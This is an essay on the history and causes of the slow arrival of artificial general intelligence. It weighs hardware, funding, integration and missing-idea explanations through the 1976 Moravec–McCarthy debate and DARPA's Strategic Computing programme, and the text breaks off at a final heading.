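# Why artificial general intelligence has lagged: weak hardware, thin funding and the difficulty of integration

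## The question and four answers to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can learn and perform roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Researchers have expected it since the 1950s, and for most of that time they have had to explain why it has not arrived. In October 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave three reasons: computers were far weaker than the brain, little money went to general as opposed to specialised AI, and it was difficult to make many interdependent components work as one system. A rival explanation is that some fundamental idea is missing.

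### General and narrow

The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the hope of building it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could take over almost any operation that needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and Goertzel used it as a book title.

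The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, meaning AI for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a rough test for narrowness, which is whether people usually have to reprogram a system after a small change in context or task before it does as well again. A system can be narrow and still excel at its task, as pocket calculators do, George Musser remarks in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*; he calls them superhuman and narrow. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme therefore grades performance and generality separately. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, summarizes the scheme and lists the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A "Competent" general system must match the median skilled adult across most tasks, so playing Go better would bring AlphaGo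 no closer to that level.

Some founders of the field did not distinguish skill at a single task from general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. According to a 1983 history he quotes, researchers in the 1950s and 60s believed that anyone who understood the essence of great chess would also understand the core of human intellect. If so, a machine that played chess like a champion would be most of the way to a general mind, and this belief partly explains the dates they forecast.

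### What AGI is late against

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first forecasts. Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to say which is which. He thought that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits to play it so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The Manchester computer of his day had a store of about 165,000 digits, so he was allowing for a store some 6,000 times larger. Conversation is only part of the full range of human tasks, and machines were late to manage even that. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports that in a March 2025 study there, judges took GPT-4.5, a large language model (a network that learns by predicting the next piece of a text), for the human 73 per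 cent of the time.

In 1957 Herbert Simon delivered a lecture, written with Allen Newell, which predicted that "in a visible future" the range of problems that machines could handle would match the range of the human mind. The blog Conversable Economist reprints the main passage in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The lecture gave no year for this prediction, but it also predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, which took forty.

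Simon (1960) wrote more boldly in *The New Science of Management Decision* that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser read the passage in context and doubts that it was a forecast of human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as manual work in rough surroundings. This doubt seems overstated, because comparative advantage determines who does which job when both could do it. A person can keep a job that a machine would do better if the machine is worth more elsewhere. Simon's claim about the technology still implies that machines would have this capability by 1980.

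Marvin Minsky of MIT allowed more time. He wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means the mid-1990s.

The most famous forecast of the period is best left out of the count. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and a researcher on the robot project described in the article called many of its quotations imaginary. The article also misspelled the robot's name and gave Turing's first name as Ronald.

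Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. Muehlhauser reproduces a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, of whom 27 per cent expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42 per cent, thought it would take more than 50 years, or until after 2022. AGI is therefore late by the predictions of the optimists, several of whom ran the leading laboratories, but hardly late by those of their more cautious colleagues.

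### Whether AGI is still absent

As of December 2026, people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), objected that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October he said it was two to three years away, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

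Academics had the same argument earlier in the year. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In Johnson's summary, they reason that people count as generally intelligent although nobody knows everything or masters every task, so it is unfair to demand perfection from a machine. The four academics sort the evidence into three tiers, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discovery. They hold that the leading language models have reached the first two and that few people ever reach the third.

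Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this changes the meaning of the term. They argue that it used to mean flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, where they find the models brittle and dependent on people to set up and check the work. They also play down AI's mathematics as isolated and sometimes obscure problems, which already looks dated. In September, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof by an internal model for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a major and well-known problem. Their point about unfamiliar settings does not depend on the mathematics example.

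Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition and one sceptical position. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a scale of capability levels, a profile on psychological tests, or efficiency in learning new skills. The economic definitions could not be applied without data on how many workers AI replaces, and sceptics reject the yes-or-no question altogether. A single author did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may have changed since.

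In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues show how a strict definition leads to the answer "no". They require AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score ten abilities at ten points each. GPT-4 got 27 and GPT-5 got 57, though both models are old by now. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories, and under this scheme skill at mathematics can't make up for that. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive also reflects differing definitions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

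The dispute makes little difference to whether AGI is late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI from the first large language models, which is about as early a date as anyone gives. Even that is decades after the 1980 that Simon predicted and well after the generation that Minsky predicted. Agüera y Arcas and Hassabis differ only on whether the delay has ended, as Hassabis thinks it continues.

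### The four explanations

According to the hardware explanation, AGI was late mainly because computers were too weak. Programs that looked hopeless on the machines of 1970 might have worked on machines with speed and memory closer to the brain's, or researchers using such machines might have found better programs sooner.

According to the funding explanation, general AI has lagged because it received too little money. Companies and government agencies paid instead for narrow systems, which could do a specific job within a few years.

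According to the integration explanation, progress lagged because researchers had programs for vision, language, memory and planning but had not made them work together. Ten components make 45 pairs, and problems can arise in how the components of any pair interact.

The missing-idea explanation is that the field lacked, or still lacks, a fundamental insight, and that until someone has it, faster machines, larger budgets and better engineering will only produce bigger systems that still do not work.

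Burnell and colleagues' list of ten cognitive faculties helps show why integration matters. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones, so a system could pass separate tests of all eight and still fail at those two. The list describes what a system can do but not how it does it, so it leaves open whether someone has to design the connections between faculties or a single network can learn them.

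### Measuring computing power

Older writing on the hardware explanation measures computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Newer writing measures the amount of computation in FLOP, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the speed of a computer in FLOP/s, the number of those operations per second. MIPS cannot be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because some instructions are not arithmetic.

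The difference between the amount and the rate of computation matters because running a system requires a certain rate, while training it requires a certain total amount, called the training compute. Training sets the system's internal numbers (its parameters) from examples, and the computation can be spread over more machines or more time.

Take an invented language model with one billion parameters. As a rule of thumb, producing one word takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so ten words a second require

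2 × 10⁹ × 10 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each word of example text. With 20 billion words that comes to

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A computer just fast enough to run this model would need 6 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 190 years, to train it. A thousand such computers, sharing the work perfectly, would need about ten weeks. The claim that computers were too weak can therefore mean either that nobody could have run a general system at a useful speed or that nobody could have afforded to train one. Training can remain unaffordable long after computers become fast enough to run the system.

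### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what their holders should expect when one circumstance changes and the others stay as they were.

| Explanation | Computers become a million times faster | Money becomes plentiful | The parts exist but stay separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AGI follows fairly soon, from methods already known or easy to find | Helps only as far as it buys enough computing power | A side issue: with enough computing power, joining the parts is ordinary work, or a single system makes them unnecessary |
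| Funding | Better narrow products; little change in general AI | General AI speeds up, after some years' delay | They stay separate because nobody pays to join them; a rich project can do it |
| Integration | Each part gets faster and the whole is still missing | More and better parts; AGI only if the money goes into joining them | No general intelligence, however good each part becomes; a large jump once they work together |
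| Missing idea | The same failures, sooner | More projects stuck at the same point, with somewhat better odds that one of them finds the idea | Joining them gives a broader system with the same basic gap |

These cases have not occurred separately in history. A millionfold gain in speed takes about twenty doublings, or forty years at one doubling every two years, and budgets and methods also change over that time. Money also buys computers, so a well-funded project that succeeds is evidence for both the hardware and funding explanations.

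### Necessary and binding conditions

All four explanations can be true together. Turing had already combined several requirements, saying that a computer would suffice if it had adequate storage, enough speed and an appropriate programme. A condition is necessary if AGI cannot arrive without it. It is binding at a given time if supplying it then would bring AGI sooner, with the other conditions left to develop as they otherwise would.

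Suppose that AGI needs a key idea, fast enough computers, enough money and a way of joining the parts, and that these come in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020 respectively. AGI then arrives in 2020, when the last of the four does. In 2004, anyone who says that any one of the four is missing is right. But having the computers in 1990 would not have brought AGI any sooner. Only joining the parts sooner would have done that, and by five years at most, because the money would still not have come until 2015.

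In practice, these conditions affect one another. Money buys computers, and faster computers let researchers try more ideas. A good idea can reduce the computation needed for a given result, which researchers call algorithmic progress. A shortage of money in 1975 could therefore have delayed AGI by delaying an idea, and the binding condition can change from one decade to the next. If computing power becomes plentiful and AGI does not appear, some other condition is binding by then, though computing power may still have been necessary.

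John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. In the remark, which Muehlhauser quotes, he said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first. McCarthy evidently thought that money and organisation were necessary but that ideas were the limiting factor. In April 2026 Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Both remarks, made 49 years apart, may be right.

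## 1976: Moravec and McCarthy on whether computers were too weak

By 1977 McCarthy had already argued about this with Hans Moravec, one of his doctoral students. Moravec was trying to make a robot vehicle at Stanford's AI laboratory steer by television camera, and he found the laboratory's computer hopelessly slow at even simple kinds of vision. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, dated 12 May 1976, he argued that slow computers explained why AI as a whole had disappointed, and estimated that they were about a million times too weak (Moravec, 1976). McCarthy wrote his comments on the paper seventeen days later.

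### The millionfold gap

Moravec started with vision because physiologists had studied the nerve cells near the retina closely enough to know roughly what they compute. Each layer of cells does something simple to the whole picture, such as finding edges or subtracting from every point the average brightness around it. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he took the picture to have a million points. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells needed for one simple operation, and he assumed that it performs a thousand such operations on each picture. The eye can take in ten pictures a second, which gives

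1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations per second, each on a million points.

He compared this with the PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories, which carried out about a million instructions a second. Even a tightly written program for one of these operations took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. Such a picture has about a sixteenth of a million points, so a full one would take 160 seconds. The computer therefore fell short by a factor of

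10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

Moravec conceded that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He thought this reduced the computation needed by about a factor of ten, and his final estimate was 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

He also estimated the whole brain's processing rate. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, or 40 × 10¹² bits per second in total. A PDP-10 processed at most about 10⁷ bits per second by the same measure. The ratio is about four million, which he rounded to a million. It fits the figure for vision if vision takes up about a tenth of the brain, as Moravec (1978) assumed in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*.

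These numbers are rough and depend heavily on how people use the computer. Moravec estimated that programs in interpreted Lisp, a language AI researchers liked because it was easy to write, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a revised version of the paper, Moravec (1978) thought that the parts of perhaps a single PDP-10 would be enough for vision if somebody rewired them for that one job. But nobody knew how to design such a circuit, and he thought programming was much the quicker route, so the shortage was of computing power that people could program.

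Moravec expected the gap to close in ten years. In 1976 a million dollars would buy about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He predicted that computing would become 100 times cheaper in the next five years and another ten times cheaper in the five after that, so by 1986 the same money would buy the equivalent of a million. He also designed a switching network to let them exchange messages. Computing did not get cheaper that fast, and no one funded a crash programme. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had hoped for an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon landings and that by the end of the 1970s it was clear there would be none.

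### Enough power to fly

Moravec compared AI with the invention of the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and animals show that intelligence is possible. Octopuses evolved theirs separately from vertebrates, which he took as a sign that intelligence is easier to make than people assumed. He argued that an aircraft with too little power for its weight is extremely hard to design, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers can then learn the finer points of lift and turbulence from bad aeroplanes that still fly.

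The history of flight only partly supports Moravec. In 1903 Samuel Langley's aircraft twice fell into the Potomac, although its engine was about four times as powerful as the one the Wright brothers used that December. The Wrights had learned to control an aircraft by flying gliders, and a more powerful engine could not make up for a lack of that knowledge. Human-powered flight, which Moravec gave as an example of how hard things get without power, supports him better. In August 1977 the Gossamer Condor flew a figure-of-eight course powered only by a cyclist, so in principle an engine had never been necessary. But by then engineers had more than seventy years of experience with engine-powered aircraft.

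Moravec thought weak computers had misdirected AI research. He believed researchers already knew brute-force solutions (methods that rely on large amounts of computation) to most AI problems but could not run them, so they spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". If he was right, weak hardware also explains much of the evidence that ideas were missing. Researchers can search for a more efficient method for decades and conclude that the field lacks a great insight, when a method they already know would work on a powerful enough computer.

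Moravec also had a theory about why so few colleagues agreed with him. Early researchers often suspected that their machines were too small, but hoped clever mathematics and better electronics would soon compensate. Computers had improved tenfold every five years, yet by 1976 the results were still "embarrassingly sparse". Anyone who said the machines were still far too weak risked making AI look impractical and losing funding. He also blamed snobbery, because many leading figures wanted AI to be like theoretical physics, where the real work is finding the laws.

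### McCarthy's objection

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that speed was sufficient or necessary for human-level intelligence. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce it, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power then available, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision" if people programmed them well enough.

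McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. Slow computers could thus hold AI back even if faster ones were not strictly necessary. The Gossamer Condor fits this view quite well.

McCarthy wrote that the statement that brute-force solutions were known for most AI problems was "simply false", and he used Moravec's own figures against it. Fully processing one picture takes a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or 160,000 seconds, about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 was about five times as fast as the PDP-10 model in Moravec's calculation and would need 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. McCarthy argued that if Moravec really knew how to solve vision by brute force, he should have been able to show it on one picture.

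Moravec allowed for unnecessary operations, which cut the figure from 1.6 million to 100,000. The KL-10 would then need only about half an hour. McCarthy thought even this allowance was too small.

### Why there was no slow success

This is a good objection, because a slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. If speed was all that was missing, there should have been a vision program that worked but took all night to process each photograph, and nobody had one.

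Memory could be part of the reason, but it gives Moravec's argument little support. The PDP-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a picture of a million points in 64 shades of grey takes 6 million, so one picture would have filled nearly two-thirds of the memory before the program had computed anything. A patient programmer could still have kept pictures and intermediate results on disk, although this would have made the program even slower.

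A better reply is that slow computers also slow the search for the right program. Nobody knew which thousand operations the visual system performs. Physiologists had worked out some of the early ones, but researchers had to guess the rest, run the program, look at its mistakes and guess again. At 160,000 seconds a picture, a test on 20 pictures takes 37 days, so a researcher with sole use of a PDP-10 could run about ten tests a year. On a computer 1.6 million times as fast, each test would take two seconds.

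Moravec made this point from his own experience in the 1978 version, without naming McCarthy. His vehicle's program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. Many of his ideas for large improvements would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower, and tests would have taken days or weeks. Some of those ideas needed hardly any programming, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, which he was almost certain would help.

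The reply preserves the hardware explanation, but in a weaker form. One long run would have been enough if researchers had already known the solutions. If they still had to find them by trial and error, they lacked ideas as well as computing power, and faster computers would have helped them find the solutions sooner. McCarthy had more or less granted this with his remark about the shortest path. Moravec still kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions in the 1978 version.

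Trial and error matters even more when the computer does it, through training. The hypothetical language model with one billion parameters needs 2 × 10⁹ operations to produce a word. At a million operations a second, a generous figure for the PDP-10, each word would take a little over half an hour, which is slow but good enough for a demonstration. Training the model takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or nearly four million years on the same machine. Someone in 1976 who had the finished parameters and enough disks could have shown that the program worked, but nobody could have found those parameters. The lack of a slow but successful program is therefore weak evidence that computers were fast enough, at least for methods that depend on a lot of training.

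### The robot cart

In *Computer Controlled Cars*, an essay from about 1969, McCarthy proposed an automatic chauffeur that would see the road through television cameras. He judged that a computer about as powerful as the PDP-10 would be fast enough but was still too big and expensive to put in a car. He expected the programming to be the hardest part and to take the longest.

Moravec's vehicle, the cart, had to cross a room without hitting anything, a much easier task than driving on a road. In the system he described in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), the cart rolled about a metre, stopped, took some pictures and waited ten to fifteen minutes while a KL-10 computed its next move. A 20-metre indoor course with three or four swerves took about five hours.

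This was the kind of slow success McCarthy had asked for, but only in a small part of vision, since the program located obstacles without recognising what they were. In a letter of recommendation, McCarthy (1980) wrote that computer scientists had had this goal for almost twenty years and that Moravec's program was the first to reach it among ordinary objects. He added that the work had involved carefully optimising the programs for speed, which is the kind of effort Moravec thought weak computers forced on people.

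The cart also shows how hard it is to separate the explanations, even in a small project. Moravec wrote in the thesis that the program was already so slow that he could hardly slow it further to improve its performance. He had also lost nine months to a damaged video transmitter. A commercial replacement cost $4,000, about ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the cart's hardware, and McCarthy made him demonstrate some computer vision before agreeing to buy it.

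A new idea finally made the cart work. An earlier program had judged distances from the cart's own motion and was wrong 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Moravec kept small lizards, and he noticed that they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He put the camera on a slide so that it could do the same, and this "broke the back of the problem". The extra views gave the program more to process, so even this idea was easier to use on a faster computer. Moravec thought that robots in the everyday world, such as servants and automatic cars, would need both new methods and more processing power.

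### How the two men remembered it

Moravec wrote a chapter called *Caution! Robot Vehicle!* for a 1991 volume in McCarthy's honour. He said McCarthy's intuition had been right about very many things, but thought it was wrong by more than a few orders of magnitude about the computing power a car would need to drive itself.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec's view in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge, and asked why faster computers should help there. Moravec answered that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computation as well as enormous knowledge. This does not really answer Hanson, since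 knowledge could still take longer to acquire than computing power. Moravec did accept that speed had limits. He thought ten researchers with supercomputers could not do enough trial and error to replace a thousand with ordinary machines.

In the same exchange, Moravec said McCarthy's disbelief was only a minor reason AI researchers had such weak computers. The major reason, he said, was that they could never afford a supercomputer.

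In his 2004 account, Moravec described McCarthy's position as the orthodoxy of the time, which held that existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In 1977, McCarthy had asked for 1.7 Einsteins. Moravec did not mention that McCarthy had thought the shortest path might well include faster computers.

McCarthy did not mention it either when he returned to the question in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007). He wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those were almost exactly the machines he and Moravec had argued about. He also held that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person at a task, its programmers do not understand the mechanisms for doing it efficiently. Moravec could have agreed with this and still wanted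 a faster computer, because he expected people to learn the efficient mechanisms from inefficient programs that worked.

McCarthy's claim about old computers is almost impossible to refute, because decades of failing to find such a program do not prove that none exists. But the claim does little to explain the delay, which depends on how long people take to find the program. On that question, McCarthy's 1976 comments were closer to Moravec's view than either man later remembered.

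They also roughly agreed on where speed mattered most. In *Ripples and Puddles*, a later essay, Moravec wrote that the idea that existing hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing". McCarthy had also been less sure about sensing, and in 1976 he wrote "perhaps" only about vision.

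## 1973 to 1993: funding cuts and the billion-dollar programmes

Moravec's complaint that AI researchers could never afford a supercomputer was about money as much as hardware. In the United States, most AI funding came from one military agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (renamed DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added). It turned away from basic AI research in the 1970s. From 1983 to 1993, it spent about a billion dollars on a programme whose declared goal was machine intelligence. If a lack of money delayed AGI, that programme should have sped up progress.

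### The cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s the agency gave a few universities large sums with little oversight. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes Allen Newell, who remembered telling the agency "in sort of general terms" what his group at Carnegie Mellon would do, and then doing what it thought was right. The Vietnam War ended this arrangement. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that stopped the Pentagon from supporting basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it the following year, but Pentagon officials had already changed their policies to match and kept the changes.

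In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he was sceptical of the whole field, most of all robotics, and credited what successes it had more to older disciplines than to AI. Support for AI then ended at all but a few British universities.

Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that considers ten options at each step has to examine 10ⁿ sequences to look n steps ahead, so a computer a million times faster lets it look only six steps further. If intelligence is mostly search, this weakens the hardware explanation. The objection does not apply to Moravec's estimate for vision, though, because he assumed a fixed thousand operations on each picture.

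Lighthill's report led the Pentagon to set up its own study group, which raised some of the same questions about DARPA's projects. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, was more hostile. He said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and he insisted on milestones and concrete results. In the early 1970s DARPA's computing office spent about 60 per cent of its money on basic research and 40 per cent on applied research. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed, while the office's total budget stagnated and inflation was high.

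The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in the early 1970s, but that the agency began to demand interim reports and tangible results. Researchers mainly lost the freedom to work on general problems, so calling all this a cut is slightly misleading. That loss matters more to the funding explanation than the totals do, because the explanation is that sponsors paid for narrow systems instead.

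DARPA did stop some work outright. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year for five years (about $110 million in all at today's prices) on programs that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, may have met the target, but researchers and officials disagreed about the tests, and DARPA ended the programme. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon, joined IBM and wrote a 1,000-word program that needed about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. McCarthy had demanded that Moravec show this kind of slow but working program for vision. DARPA did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

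### Japan, Britain and a consortium in Texas

Funding returned because of Japan. In October 1981 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human-like intelligence. The engineers planned to write programs in formal logic and run them on many processors at once. The government spent around 54 billion yen, about $400 million at the time and a little over $1 billion today. The parallel machines worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people had reason to want them. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project strengthened Japan's computer industry without putting it ahead of America's.

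Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, or rather more than £1 billion today. Government paid somewhat over half and industry the rest. AI returned to favour, ten years after Lighthill, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The programme also funded other fields, including chips and software engineering. American companies pooled some of their research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in Austin, Texas.

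One MCC project bears directly on the funding explanation because it sought general knowledge rather than a product. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand as formal statements that a computer could reason with. Lenat hoped that once the program contained enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. Cyc had unusually patient backers and outlived the consortium by many years, but it never became generally intelligent, and impatient funders are a poor explanation for that. However, Cyc tried only one method, so it is little evidence of what other researchers might have done with similar support.

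### The plan for Strategic Computing

DARPA's own programme, Strategic Computing, is the best test of the period because it was large, it aimed at machine intelligence, and the historians Roland and Shiman had access to many of its records. They put its spending from 1983 to 1993 at $1,000,417,775.68, or roughly $2.7 billion today. The programme was conceived by Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, persuaded Congress to fund it, and American fears about Japan helped him considerably.

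Kahn drew the programme as a pyramid. Shared equipment and networks formed the base. Microchips came next, followed by new computer architectures, especially ones with many processors working in parallel. The next layer was AI software for vision, speech, written language and "expert systems", which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The top layer held applications for the three armed services. The Army would get an Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Air Force a Pilot's Associate to advise the crew in the cockpit, and the Navy a system for battle management. DARPA meant to develop all the layers at once and join them as they matured.

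The planners took the shortage of computing power seriously. They wanted the vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 km/h, and estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Machines in 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. The upper figure matches Moravec's 1976 estimate of 100,000 PDP-10s, at a million instructions per second each. The vehicle's expert system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The computer also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

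Kahn and Cooper disagreed about how to reach that goal. Kahn wanted to improve the chips, architectures and software and see what became possible. He liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described in advance what they would find. Cooper, who had directed a NASA centre, wanted specific applications with dates, partly because Congress would not pay for anything vaguer. The final plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's time lines, which Roland and Shiman consider incompatible.

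### Computers for the researchers

DARPA also set out to relieve the shortage of computers in AI laboratories. Ronald Ohlander, who managed its AI projects, started a scheme to buy machines in bulk, according to the Good Science Project, a science-policy group. The first order, in March 1984, was for 30 Symbolics computers, which cost $2.8 million in total, or about $93,000 each (some $300,000 today). These were "Lisp machines", designed to run Lisp programs efficiently. Buyers often got discounts of 35 to 45 per cent.

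Such a machine could recover some of the speed that programs lost to interpreted Lisp, a loss Moravec had complained about. A researcher who had one also no longer had to share the laboratory's main computer. This was a real improvement, but far smaller than a factor of a million.

The scheme's equipment also became outdated quickly. By 1986 most researchers preferred general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which ran Lisp well enough and cost a third or a quarter as much. DARPA had left the choice of equipment to the researchers, who had not foreseen how fast the commercial market would move. DARPA spent a little over $15 million on the scheme between 1984 and 1992, about 1.5 per cent of the whole programme. Most of its effort on computing power went into inventing new machines instead.

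### The vehicle, the cockpit and the fleet

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, worth $10.6 million (about $34 million today), for the Autonomous Land Vehicle in August 1984. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a road for a kilometre at walking pace, steering by vision for about 85 per cent of the way, and in 1986 it reached 20 km/h on a longer track with a few obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself around gullies, bushes and rocks.

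The demonstrations made the vehicle look better than it was. According to the Good Science Project, a change in the light or a new shadow could alter the vehicle's behaviour from one day to the next. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. DARPA had started the applications before the research that was supposed to supply them. MIT, for example, did not get its contract for parallel vision programs until August 1985, three months after the first demonstration, so Martin Marietta built the vehicle from parts it could buy. In late 1987 Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told DARPA that much of the company's effort went into "shopping" for existing techniques to put on a show. The Army had never asked for the vehicle, and one officer pointed out that something so big, slow and white would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April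 1988.

A cheaper project did better. Ohlander had worried that Martin Marietta would be too busy with demonstrations to try new ideas, so DARPA set aside $1.2 million for Carnegie Mellon to build two test vehicles of its own, called NavLabs. A graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a small neural network to steer from example pictures of roads, where others had written rules for finding the edges of the road. In 1995 a later NavLab drove from Washington to San Diego and steered itself for 98 per cent of the way, using software that combined this approach with a simple model of the road. Staying on a highway is much easier than crossing open country, but the episode still fits the missing-idea explanation well, because the extra money paid for more attempts and one of them, outside the main project, produced a good idea.

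The Pilot's Associate got further than the Army's vehicle before it failed. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft, about $66 million together at today's prices. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. This was another program that worked but was too slow. Because it was too slow only by a factor of six, its managers reasonably expected faster computers to solve the problem.

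The software was a harder problem. The system consisted of five expert systems for tasks such as tactics and mission planning. Each had its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice, which is the integration problem on a small scale. Lockheed's engineers made progress on this problem by giving the system a shared representation of the pilot's plans and goals. But the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the two aircraft would end up after them, and the project ended without a system that was fit for combat. Its Air Force managers wrote in 1991 that it had "often needed nonexistent technology".

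Battle management was the success. The Navy gave the developers a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and supplied it with the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried the programs and reported their faults. By 1987 the system could finish some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours. Using it for anything other than fleets would have required starting again with new rules, so it was thoroughly narrow by Goertzel's test.

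### Fast machines, speech and vision

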